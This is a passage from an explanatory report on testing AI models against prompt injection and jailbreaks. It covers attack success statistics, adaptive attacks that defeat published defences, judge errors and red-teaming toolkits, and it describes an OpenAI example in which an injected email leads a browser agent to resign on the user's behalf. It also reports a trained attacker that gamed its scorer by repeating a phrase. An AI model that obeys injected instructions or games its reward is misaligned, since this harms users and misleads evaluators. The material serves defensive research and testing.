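Real attempts aren't independent. Shade learns from its failures, which should make later attempts better, but it might also keep pursuing one unpromising idea. That may be why some of the goals survived.

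Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 is clearly better than Opus 4.5 against an attacker with one attempt, but no better against an attacker with 200. With safeguards, it is ahead by one goal at 200 attempts. The test had only 14 goals, and even if Anthropic had drawn them at random, 11 out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 95%. Anthropic says that its attacker was strong and optimised against Claude, that the model could always discover the injection, and that the scenario was simplified. It says rates in real use would therefore likely be lower.

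A setting can change an attack's success rate over many attempts without changing the rate for a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled a model's answers to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, where temperature controls how random the output is. The average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts became much more varied. At a temperature of zero, a prompt that fails once will generally fail again, so an attacker gains little by repeating it, but with more randomness a later attempt can succeed.

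### Zero successes

A goal that survives 200 attempts isn't necessarily safe. If each independent attempt has a true success rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5%, the usual statistical cut-off, gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

so a model with a true rate of nearly 1.5% could still produce a clean sheet about one time in 20. A handy approximation for the upper limit after $n$ failed attempts is $3/n$. To rule out a rate of 0.05% in this way, a tester would need about 6,000 failures in a row.

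Even an attack success rate as low as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% matters for a widely used product, because it would mean about 500 successes in a million attempts. At the same rate, a single attacker making 200 independent attempts would have roughly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

How much this matters depends on the attack. An attacker who can email one victim 200 times cares about the chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, but one who sends a single email to 200,000 people cares about the share of inboxes it works on. The Gemini figures estimate that share.

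### Fixed and adaptive attacks

This arithmetic assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 twice to see how wrong that assumption can be. In the first round, they optimised attacks against the undefended model and then switched each defence on. In the second, they optimised the attacks with the defence in place. Both rounds used the same scenario, stealing a passport number through a calendar function, in which TAP had succeeded against the undefended model in every test conversation.

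The table gives the share of test conversations in which the attack succeeded, taking whichever of TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search did best.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes injections to the model, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text with special tokens | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
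| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that looks statistically unusual | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Checks whether the response follows orders in the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Checks whether the response makes sense given only the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

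Most defences did worse against the adaptive attacks, and taking the best of three methods hides some of the largest changes. Against Actor-Critic alone, Spotlighting let through 18.0% of the fixed attacks and 82.4% of the adaptive ones. A developer who had tested only with the fixed attacks would have thought Spotlighting a fairly good defence.

Adapting didn't always help the attacker. The success rate fell slightly for the perplexity filter and sharply for the retrieved-data classifier. Counting each attack method separately, the adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of 24 cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models give the search a poor signal to follow but remain vulnerable to attacks prepared elsewhere. An attacker can still use the older attack, so the fairest figure for each defence is the higher of the two success rates, which is 68.2% for the retrieved-data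 classifier.

Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, but an adaptive search succeeded in more than 95% of cases. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark, and the search reached 96%.

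These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and picked whichever attack they thought most likely to work. They also gave the attacker generous help, including the confidence scores of the classifiers it was trying to evade. But secrecy would not have protected at least one defence, MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it makes the same tool calls. Attacks on MELON succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

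Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can prove a defence broken but never robust. A low attack success rate shows only that the testers' attacks mostly failed, so its value as evidence depends on how hard they tried.

### When a test reaches zero

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the limit that their scores no longer distinguish them. The original version of Anthropic's computer-use test was saturated, with attacks succeeding 0% of the time against both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which achieved 78.6% of its goals against the same Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts. The earlier 0% was therefore a badly misleading measure of the model's security.

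On another test, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's system card, that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The larger uncertainty is whether a better attacker would succeed more often, as Gray Swan's did on the previous test. The models still differ on Gray Swan's more general injection test, where 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts on Opus 5, down from 5.5% on Opus 4.8.

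### Charging the attacker for compute

Testers can always give the attacker more attempts, so they have to decide how many are reasonable. Nasr and colleagues assume, as security researchers generally do, that the attacker has plentiful computing power. They don't count a defence as secure if a day on a cluster of GPUs (the processors that run AI models) would defeat it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) start from the attacker's budget instead. They argue that real attackers stop when an attack costs more than it is worth, so a defender can succeed by making attacks expensive.

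They point out that a model which complies at once and a model which holds out for nine attempts both score 100% within ten. Attempts also vary in price, since a single step of a gradient attack may run the target model more than a hundred times. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and plot the success rate against the total spent. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average compute used by then, the compute needed to reach a success rate of $\tau$ is

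$$C_{@\tau} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge \tau\right\}$$

With $\tau$ at 50%, counting operations distinguishes attacks that have the same success rate. Against the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient attack GCG and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates both succeeded every time within ten steps. GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach 50%, and the templates needed 9.2 trillion.

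The compute an attack needs to reach a given success rate is hard to compare between models of different sizes, because each step takes more compute on a larger model. Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% success rose by a factor of 20, from 20.0 to 399.7 trillion operations. Most of that increase comes from model size, since the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and the compute per GCG step is roughly proportional to that number. The larger model was also somewhat harder to attack, as GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. The templates' success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

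Compute also matters less when an attacker can reuse an attack on many targets. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG attacks on one open model and used them on another, where they succeeded for 15% of requests within ten steps without any optimisation against the second model. An injection that works on many inboxes, like those in the Gemini tests, can also be reused, so an amount of compute that would deter an attack on one person may be trivial for an attack on thousands.

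So far Ehghaghi and colleagues have applied the method only to jailbreaks of small open models, and have not tested attacks adapted to a defence. They use an 8-billion-parameter model to judge every reply, and acknowledge that its errors limit their results.

### Errors by the judge

An automatic judge can go wrong in two ways. Its precision is the share of the replies it flags that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. The true success rate on a set of replies is then

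$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it caught nearly all the successful jailbreaks, but about one in six of the replies it flagged were false alarms. Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

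If 40 out of 100 replies are harmful and those figures hold, the classifier would flag about 47 replies and the chat model with the lowest recall would flag about 3. Two researchers with identical replies could therefore report success rates of 47% and 3%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting reported rates for the judge's precision. That removes false alarms, but it doesn't raise the chat model's 3%, which is low because the model missed harmful replies.

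False alarms matter much more when the attacker has many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of a perfectly safe model's replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%, so nearly every scenario would be counted as broken. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a human audit in which the leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the kinds of text that attacks produce. It suggests that judge errors account for some of the reported gains of Best-of-N, a method that keeps trying random variations of a prompt until one works.

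Nasr and colleagues found that one of their trained attackers had exploited its scoring system when attacking the StruQ defence. It raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The high score was therefore not evidence that StruQ had failed in any way that mattered.

Grading errors also affect tests of prompt injection. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases within 100 attempts. Anthropic's later system card gives 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts, on what appears to be a revised version of that benchmark. By then Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped including direct injections. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the difference each change explains, but neither change made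 the model more secure.

### The user's task

The first SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B would have looked perfect if judged only by attack success rate, but it could barely do its job. Testers therefore also need to report how often the model finishes the user's task, both without an attack and during one. They need the figure during attacks because a model that works well on clean inputs may still give up whenever it detects an attack. Anyone could then disable an assistant by sending it a suspicious email.

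One combined measure is the share of attacked tasks in which the attack fails and the user still gets what they asked for. It is harder to game than the attack success rate, since a model that refuses every task scores zero. But it can't replace the attack success rate, because a harmless refusal and a stolen passport number lower it by the same amount.

The warning looks excellent among the Gemini defences, with an attack success rate of 10.8%, but Shi and colleagues doubt that it would suit every product. It forbids the model to reveal private data, and people sometimes want an assistant to send their passport number to a hotel or an airline. The perplexity filter can also interfere with legitimate use, because Google DeepMind set it to flag 1% of harmless text, and it still let through nearly all of the fixed attacks.

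Anthropic faced the trade-off when it updated the safeguards for its browser products. In the test with 389 scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.6 with standard thinking succeeded in one scenario (0.26%) under the old safeguards and three (0.77%) under the new ones. The rate tripled, but a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance. Anthropic also reports that the new safeguards raise 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic.

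## How do test pipelines and public toolkits carry this work into products?

A measured success rate goes out of date when the model, the product or the attacks change, which happens often once a product is in use. Developers therefore build their tests into a pipeline they can rerun for every new version. The large AI developers do this for their own models, while companies that build on someone else's model have to assemble a smaller pipeline, usually from public toolkits.

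### From threat model to release

The pipeline starts with a threat model. The inbox example had one attacker, one channel and one goal, but a real product has many of each, and it is easy to leave some out. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a checklist of ways that agents fail. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised it after a year of testing. Some failures on the original list, such as agent impersonation, exist only in agents. Others are known problems that get worse in agents, such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent keeps for later.

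The team then turns the threat model into scenarios that software can run. For Gemini, Shi and colleagues define each scenario by the private data at stake (a passport number, social security number or password reset token), the format of the retrieved content (plain text or JSON) and the function the attacker exploits (email or calendar). These options combine into 12 scenarios.

They keep attack methods separate from scenarios, so testers can run each new method on every old scenario and every old method on each new scenario. Google DeepMind runs the suite continuously against both old and new versions of Gemini. Retesting the old versions is useful because a new model may score worse than its predecessor did last year only because the attacks have improved.

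Each scenario also needs an automatic judge and some test conversations that weren't used to develop the attack. Shi and colleagues set such conversations aside, but choose each method's best attack text by its score on them, which slightly overstates the attack's success rate. With fewer than 20 texts per method and 500 test conversations, the overstatement is probably at most about four percentage points.

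A developer can also overestimate a model's safety by testing it on attacks that were in its training data. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* recommends two kinds of test to prevent this. The team building the model runs "development evaluations" throughout training to compare it with its launch criteria. A group outside that team runs "assurance evaluations" at major milestones, tightly controls the test data, and shares only high-level findings with the people training the model.

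Launch criteria need a number, a unit and enough tests to support them. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. Seeing no successful attacks in 100 independent attempts isn't enough, because the $3/n$ approximation puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%. The developer would need about 300 attempts with no successes. The developer should also set a minimum for task completion.

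After release, the developer monitors the product for real attacks and keeps running its own test attacks. It uses the successful ones in the next round of training. An attack used in training is no longer a fair test of the next model, so the developer has to keep adding new attacks to the test set.

### The ChatGPT Atlas update

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one round of this cycle. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which the model views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The agent may encounter hostile text in emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts or any web page. Since it can do much of what the user can do in a browser, a successful attack could make it send money, delete files or leak mail.

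OpenAI's attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, much like GPT-Red, which the company described seven months later. Like GPT-Red, it could test and revise draft attacks before committing to a final version. A simulator ran the browser agent as though it had encountered each draft, then returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This record gave OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

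OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection and could steer the browser agent through a harmful task lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI says most earlier automated red-teaming had only made agents produce a particular phrase or call one unintended tool. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

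In OpenAI's published example, an attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions, and resigns on the user's behalf without ever writing the out-of-office reply.

The judge from the Gemini email scenario would have missed this attack, because it checks whether private data went to the attacker's address. The resignation letter needn't contain private data, and it goes to someone the user might well write to. A judge for this scenario has to check whether the user asked for the letter. Testers will find such attacks only if their threat model includes harmful actions as well as leaks.

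OpenAI trained an updated agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that the current agent failed to resist. It then rolled out the new model to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, though it describes these changes only in general terms. OpenAI can use records of successful attacks to find where to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context, or system-level protections. When it sees outside attackers using a new technique, it can imitate them in the same loop.

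OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, including sending an email. A user who read the request properly would stop the resignation letter, but someone who approved requests out of habit might not.

The Atlas case is good evidence that an automated attacker can find serious problems that people had missed, but much weaker evidence that the update made Atlas secure. OpenAI doesn't report success rates before or after the update, the number of attempts or a release threshold, and doesn't say whether it trained a new attacker against the updated model. It calls the early results promising but says prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved".

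### Tools for companies that build on someone else's model

Most companies can't copy this process in full. They don't control how the developer trains the model, and if the model is closed, they can't give a red-team attacker the model's full reasoning. But they can choose which model to use, write its instructions, limit its tools, add safeguards and test the result.

Several free toolkits help bring this work into products. Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* includes guidance and software, such as LLM Comparator for comparing models' responses. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is an open-source framework for attacking models and applications, and Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* runs PyRIT's attacks as a cloud service. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* tries a large library of known attacks on a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for writing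 and running evaluations. Meta's tools are mostly safeguards that screen text while a product runs.

| Tool | What goes in | What it runs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Comparator (Google) | Responses from two models, prompts or tunings | A side-by-side comparison | An assessment of how the responses differ |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | A target, a test scenario and a configuration | Attacks over one or more turns, then scorers | Stored conversations, scores and attack results |
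| AI Red Teaming Agent (Microsoft) | A model or agent, risk categories and attack strategies | Generated attacks and automatic evaluators | Success rates by risk and type of attack |
| garak (NVIDIA) | A model or a web endpoint | Attack "probes" and failure "detectors" | Failure rates, a full report and a log of successful attacks |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | A dataset of inputs and targets, and a model | "Solvers", which can include an agent with tools, then scorers | Scores and a log of each sample |
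| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | A piece of text | A small classifier | A "benign" or "malicious" label |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | A message to or from an agent | One or more scanners | A decision such as allow or block, with a reason and a score |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Text and images | A larger classifier | "Safe" or "unsafe", with any categories violated |

The toolkits vary a lot in how well they cover prompts that arrive through an application. Google's focuses mainly on harmful content. The public benchmarks it recommends cover stereotypes, toxic language and factual accuracy, and its ShieldGemma classifiers also check content. Google lists prompt injection as a target for red teams, but defines it as input that lets "the user" do something unauthorised. That definition excludes attacks such as malicious emails, where the user is the victim.

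garak is easy to start using, since by default it runs every probe it has on the chosen model. NVIDIA includes probes for jailbreaks, encoded instructions and Riley Goodside's early prompt injections, as well as for problems such as invented software packages. It can also test an application through a web endpoint. But a passing result may only mean that the attacks were weak or familiar. One probe has a language model react to the target's replies, but that attacker is a fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, and NVIDIA labels the probe a prototype.

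garak's failure rates also need careful reading. It generates ten responses per prompt by default, so a result of 840 responses covers only 84 prompts. A failure rate of 10% could mean that every prompt failed once, or that about eight prompts failed every time.

PyRIT has stronger attacks, including TAP, and a graphical interface for attacking a system by hand. It can reach a complete application through its web interface or by automating a browser. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, the built-in scenarios cover harmful content, jailbreaks, leaks, scams and similar risks, so many of them test what a hostile user might type. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT doesn't natively model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. A tester who wants to know whether a malicious email can trigger a payment has to add that modeling.

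Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent tests whether an agent can be attacked through documents and emails. It pairs a harmless user request with a simulated document or email containing a placeholder, replaces the placeholder with an attack, and passes the result to the agent being tested through a mock tool. It then checks whether that agent leaks data or takes a prohibited action (Microsoft, 2025). A person at the company whose agent is being tested must first confirm the list of prohibited actions, because only the company knows what its agent shouldn't do.

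Microsoft says its red-teaming tool supports agents that are hosted on its Foundry platform and use Azure tools, but not agents that use custom functions, browser automation or computer use. The tests for data leaks and prohibited actions are in English and last a single turn. Many of the tool's attack strategies rewrite a prompt in a code such as Base64 or Morse, although others build up over several turns. Its leak detector looks for text in the format of sensitive data, so it can count an invented bank account number as a leak. Microsoft recommends that people review the results before acting on them.

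Tests of an application measure more than the model. Microsoft published results for one document-retrieval application that ran with three models. The attack success rate was 0% with gpt-4o-mini, 2% with llama3.1:8b and 12.5% with hermes3:3b. But gpt-4o-mini ran on Azure, where a content filter stopped many of the attacks, so the 0% is a result for the model and filter combined.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* classifiers filter text inside the product itself. The two versions have 22 million and 86 million parameters, small enough to check a lot of text with little compute. They read at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises splitting longer text and scanning the parts in parallel. An attack spread over two parts might then look harmless in both. Meta trained the classifiers on known attacks and recommends fine-tuning them on data from the application where they will run, which suggests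 that Meta doesn't expect them to work equally well in every application.

LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard with other scanners, including CodeShield, which looks for insecure code, and AlignmentCheck, which Meta describes as an auditor that checks an agent's reasoning for departures from the user's goal. AlignmentCheck could catch an attack with no suspicious wording, such as the resignation email, if the agent's reasoning reveals the change of plan. Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, checks content, so it would have no obvious reason to flag a polite resignation letter. Meta's *Llama Protections* also offers CyberSecEval, a set of security tests that includes prompt injection through text and images, and warns that no single filter prevents every risk.

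Inspect requires more work but has fewer limits. The tester can write custom tools, run an agent from another framework, and keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute says Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, but for an unusual product the tester still has to supply the attacks and decide what counts as success.

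AgentDojo saves some of that work because researchers can keep its simulated tools, tasks and scoring while changing the model, the defence or the attacker. They have therefore been able to run newer attacks on its tasks than the fixed ones it came with, including AutoInject and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search. A good score on AgentDojo is still weak evidence of performance with a tool that only one company has, so that company needs its own scenarios.

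### Testing a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online marketplace builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. The assistant can look up order records, which include sellers' notes. An attacker can therefore give the model instructions through a customer's message (a direct injection) or a seller's note (an indirect one).

The marketplace starts with three goals an attacker might have: extracting confidential instructions, getting the assistant to promise a discount that doesn't exist, and sending a customer to a fake payment page. For each goal, it writes ten conversations in each of the two channels, making 20 scenarios. An adaptive attacker gets ten attempts at each scenario. The marketplace will release the assistant only if the attacker achieves each goal in at most two of its 20 scenarios and the assistant completes at least 95% of 200 ordinary requests.

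The first version passes. The marketplace then gives the assistant a tool for issuing refunds and adds a fourth attack goal to its tests, getting a refund that the customer isn't owed. It also reruns all the old tests, because the instructions that come with the tool might affect how the model handles everything else. The invented results below include a third round, run after the marketplace fixed a problem with refunds.

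| Test | First version | With refund tool | With refund tool and payment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential instructions | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| False discount | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Fake payment page | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Unjustified refund paid | Not possible | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary requests completed | 194 of 200 | 193 of 200 | 191 of 200 |

The second version fails because of the refunds. The model is the same and sellers could always write notes, but a note that could previously make the assistant say something false can now make it pay out money. If the marketplace had looked only at the total, it would have seen attacks succeed in 9 of 80 scenarios, or about 11%, and might have missed how serious the refund problem was. The extra success for the fake payment page could easily be chance.

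The marketplace can't retrain the model, so it changes the refund software. Small refunds now go through automatically only if the warehouse has recorded a return, and staff must approve the rest. Microsoft similarly classes financial transactions as high-risk actions that need a person's explicit authorisation. In the third round the model still requests an unjustified refund in five scenarios, but the software pays none of them. The marketplace should record both the number of unjustified requests and the number paid, since the requests show what would happen if the payment check failed.

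Zero out of 20 would be weak evidence by itself, because the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The marketplace has a better reason to trust the payment check, which is ordinary code that the attacker's wording can't influence. Someone could still get past it by faking a return at the warehouse, which no test of the model would find. The check also stops two legitimate refunds, though the assistant stays just above the 95% minimum.

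PyRIT could send the attacks in customers' messages through the assistant's web interface. To test the attacks in sellers' notes, the marketplace could use Inspect to build a fake order system and check whether the refund function runs. The AI Red Teaming Agent wouldn't suit this product if the refund tool were a custom function.

The five refund attacks stay in the test set for later versions, including any that use a newer model, since newer models aren't always safer. In an older comparison by NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoded injections than an earlier GPT-3 model. The marketplace could also use the attacks to fine-tune a filter such as Prompt Guard 2. Fine-tuning the main model on them, where its developer allows this, might change its resistance to other attacks, so the marketplace would need to run the full set of tests again.

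### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing by providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a group that usually doesn't include companies like this marketplace. A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate other models.

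Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate such risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

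Article 55 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts. It covers large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights, so one fraudulent refund would be far too small to count, though an injection that worked on millions of inboxes might. The article also requires adversarial testing of the model, whereas the marketplace's problem appeared only when it combined the model with sellers' notes and a refund tool. The model's provider could fully comply with Article 55 without testing that combination, and the marketplace doesn't take on the duty simply by adding the tool.

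## Does robustness learned in one context carry over to another?

A provider that tests only its model relies on the model's robustness carrying over to applications it has never seen. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of it does. Protection against familiar attacks can carry over surprisingly well, even from recipe questions to web browsing. But changing only the channel has tripled an attack's success rate, and attackers who adapt often succeed in both the old context and the new one.

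### Measuring the transfer gap

The transfer gap is the attack success rate in a context that the model's training didn't cover, minus the rate in a context that it did. Mishra and colleagues define it for channels. They give a model a set of problems, attack it through channel $c$, and have it answer again. The attack success rate $\mathrm{ASR}_c$ is a conditional rate, the share of the problems solved before the attack that the model gets wrong after it. For a training channel $tr$ and a test channel $ev$, the transfer gap is

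$$\Delta_{tr \to ev} = \mathrm{ASR}_{ev} - \mathrm{ASR}_{tr}$$

A positive gap doesn't prove that the training failed to carry over, because attacks through the test channel may have succeeded more often even before training. Suppose attacks on an untrained model succeed 40% of the time in chat messages and 60% in documents, and training on chat messages halves both rates. The gap is then 10 points, even though the training helped proportionally as much in documents as in chat. A gap of zero doesn't show that a model is robust either, since a model that fails half the time in every channel also has a gap of zero. Interpreting the gap therefore requires knowing the success rates in both channels before and after training.

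### The same attack in a different wrapper

Mishra and colleagues kept the text of each attack fixed and changed only how it reached the model. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on arithmetic word problems from the standard GSM8K collection. Some attacks presented a false answer as already verified, some offered a faulty chain of reasoning, and some told the model to disregard its earlier work. Each could arrive as a follow-up message in the conversation, a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another AI agent.

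The researchers first tested six snapshots of a model trained only against attacks in follow-up messages. These attacks succeeded in 173 of 960 cases (18%). When the same text came as a retrieved document, it succeeded in 509 of 960 (53%), a transfer gap of 35 percentage points. The six snapshots probably answered many of the same problems, so the 960 cases aren't fully independent, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

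Some of the gap was probably there before training. On the untrained model, attacks succeeded 41.4% of the time in follow-up messages and 65.5% in documents. If the snapshots started from that model, training cut the success rate by 57% for follow-up messages and by 19% for documents, so the protection carried over to documents, but the reduction was only about a third as large.

Other models also treat the channels differently without any special training. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and all three were least vulnerable to follow-up messages. Each model's best and worst channels differed by 22 to 25 points.

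A model that followed the instruction hierarchy would, if anything, show the opposite pattern, because a user's message outranks a tool output or a document. But many of these attacks supply a false fact instead of an order, and it is often reasonable to trust a document over a casual remark. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the more formal wrappers appear more authoritative, but they don't claim to have proved this, because the wrappers also differ in formatting, position and source labels. Their explanation fits Ye and colleagues' theory that models infer who wrote a passage from how it sounds.

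### Training on the channel that carries the attack

TRACER, Mishra and colleagues' training method, makes the channel part of the training. In each episode the model solves a problem, the training system picks a channel and delivers an attack through it, and the model answers again. The second answer earns a reward with five weighted parts:

- whether the answer is right (0.25)
- whether the steps of the reasoning are valid (0.25)
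- whether the reasoning keeps the sound statements from the first attempt (0.20)
- whether the model changed its answer only when the evidence justified it (0.20)
- a penalty for a correct answer that is much longer than the first (0.10)

TRACER also adds a loss that compares the model's word choices before and after the attack. For a token $z_t$ in an important passage of the first solution, the loss is

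$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{0}\,\|\,p_t^{c}\right) - (1-\alpha)\log p_t^{c}(z_t)$$

Here $p_t^{0}$ and $p_t^{c}$ are the model's probability distributions over the next token before and after the attack. The KL term measures how far apart the two distributions are, so reducing it pulls the model back towards its original reasoning. The other term makes the original token more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss applies only when the first answer was right and the new evidence is false, because otherwise it would train the model to keep its wrong answers.

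Most of the benefit came from training on documents that contained attacks. Attacks in documents succeeded 65.5% of the time before training and 21.3% of the time after training that rewarded only correct answers. The full reward lowered the success rate to 13.8%, and the extra loss lowered it to 6.1%.

Mishra and colleagues then trained separate versions of the model on different channels and tested each version on all four. The table shows the attack success rate for each combination.

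| Channels used in training | Follow-up message | Retrieved document | Tool output | Agent message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% | 53.2% |
| Documents | 14.5% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 18.2% |
| Tool outputs | 20.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 17.8% |
| Agent messages | 19.6% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 20.0% |
| Documents and tool outputs | 11.3% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% | 13.9% |

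The document specialist resists attacks in documents very well, but attacks succeed about four times as often when they arrive in tool outputs or agent messages. Even so, training on documents more than halved the success rate of attacks in tool outputs, which were not part of that training. The tool specialist is less robust in its own channel than the document specialist is on documents, but it is nearly as robust in the other channels, where attack success rates are at most about 5 points higher. The agent specialist does best on documents rather than in its own channel.

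Training on both documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average attack success rate, but not the best protection in every channel. Attacks in tool outputs succeeded 21.7% of the time against the jointly trained model and 15.0% against the tool specialist. An attacker who can choose the channel will use the weakest one. In each model's weakest channel, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time against the joint model and 20.2% against the tool specialist, a difference too small to rank them.

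Small gaps between channels also appeared in a model that wasn't robust. After one pass through its training data, the tool specialist still failed 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the channel. Further training lowered the rates to between 15% and 20%.

The application's own instructions also affect robustness. In another test, Mishra and colleagues added or removed the document wrapper and a system prompt written for retrieved documents. Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time with both in place, 10.0% with only the wrapper, 11.3% with only the prompt and 60.5% with neither. A company that rewrites the system prompt might therefore lose some protection even if the model stays the same.

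A larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, did better with less training. Its average attack success rate across the four channels started at 24.3%, and one pass of training on documents reduced it to 9.4%. Two more passes raised it slightly, to 10.8%. The rate for documents also rose, from 10.4% to 13.6%, so the extra passes didn't improve protection even in the channel used for training.

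These results are good evidence that the channel matters, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in real products. Getting an arithmetic problem wrong isn't much like forwarding someone's inbox. An attack also counts as successful if the model makes any mistake when it answers again, even one the attack didn't cause. Full TRACER training covered only two small models from one family. On general-knowledge questions, the trained 3-billion-parameter models still resisted most attacks but got many questions wrong even without an attack.

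The attacks were also mostly fixed templates. The document specialist's failure rate on documents, the channel it was trained on, rose from 6.1% to 23.8% when the attacks were written with TRACER's training in mind. That is nearly as high as its failure rates for ordinary attacks in tool outputs and agent messages, so changing the attack raised the failure rate about as much as changing the channel.

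### GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks it had not seen

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 involve a far more capable model and far more realistic tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI had trained by self-play. They held out from training one dataset for each broad kind of application, such as web search or function calling, and all of agentic coding, in which the model works with files, repositories and other software tools. They also ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half.

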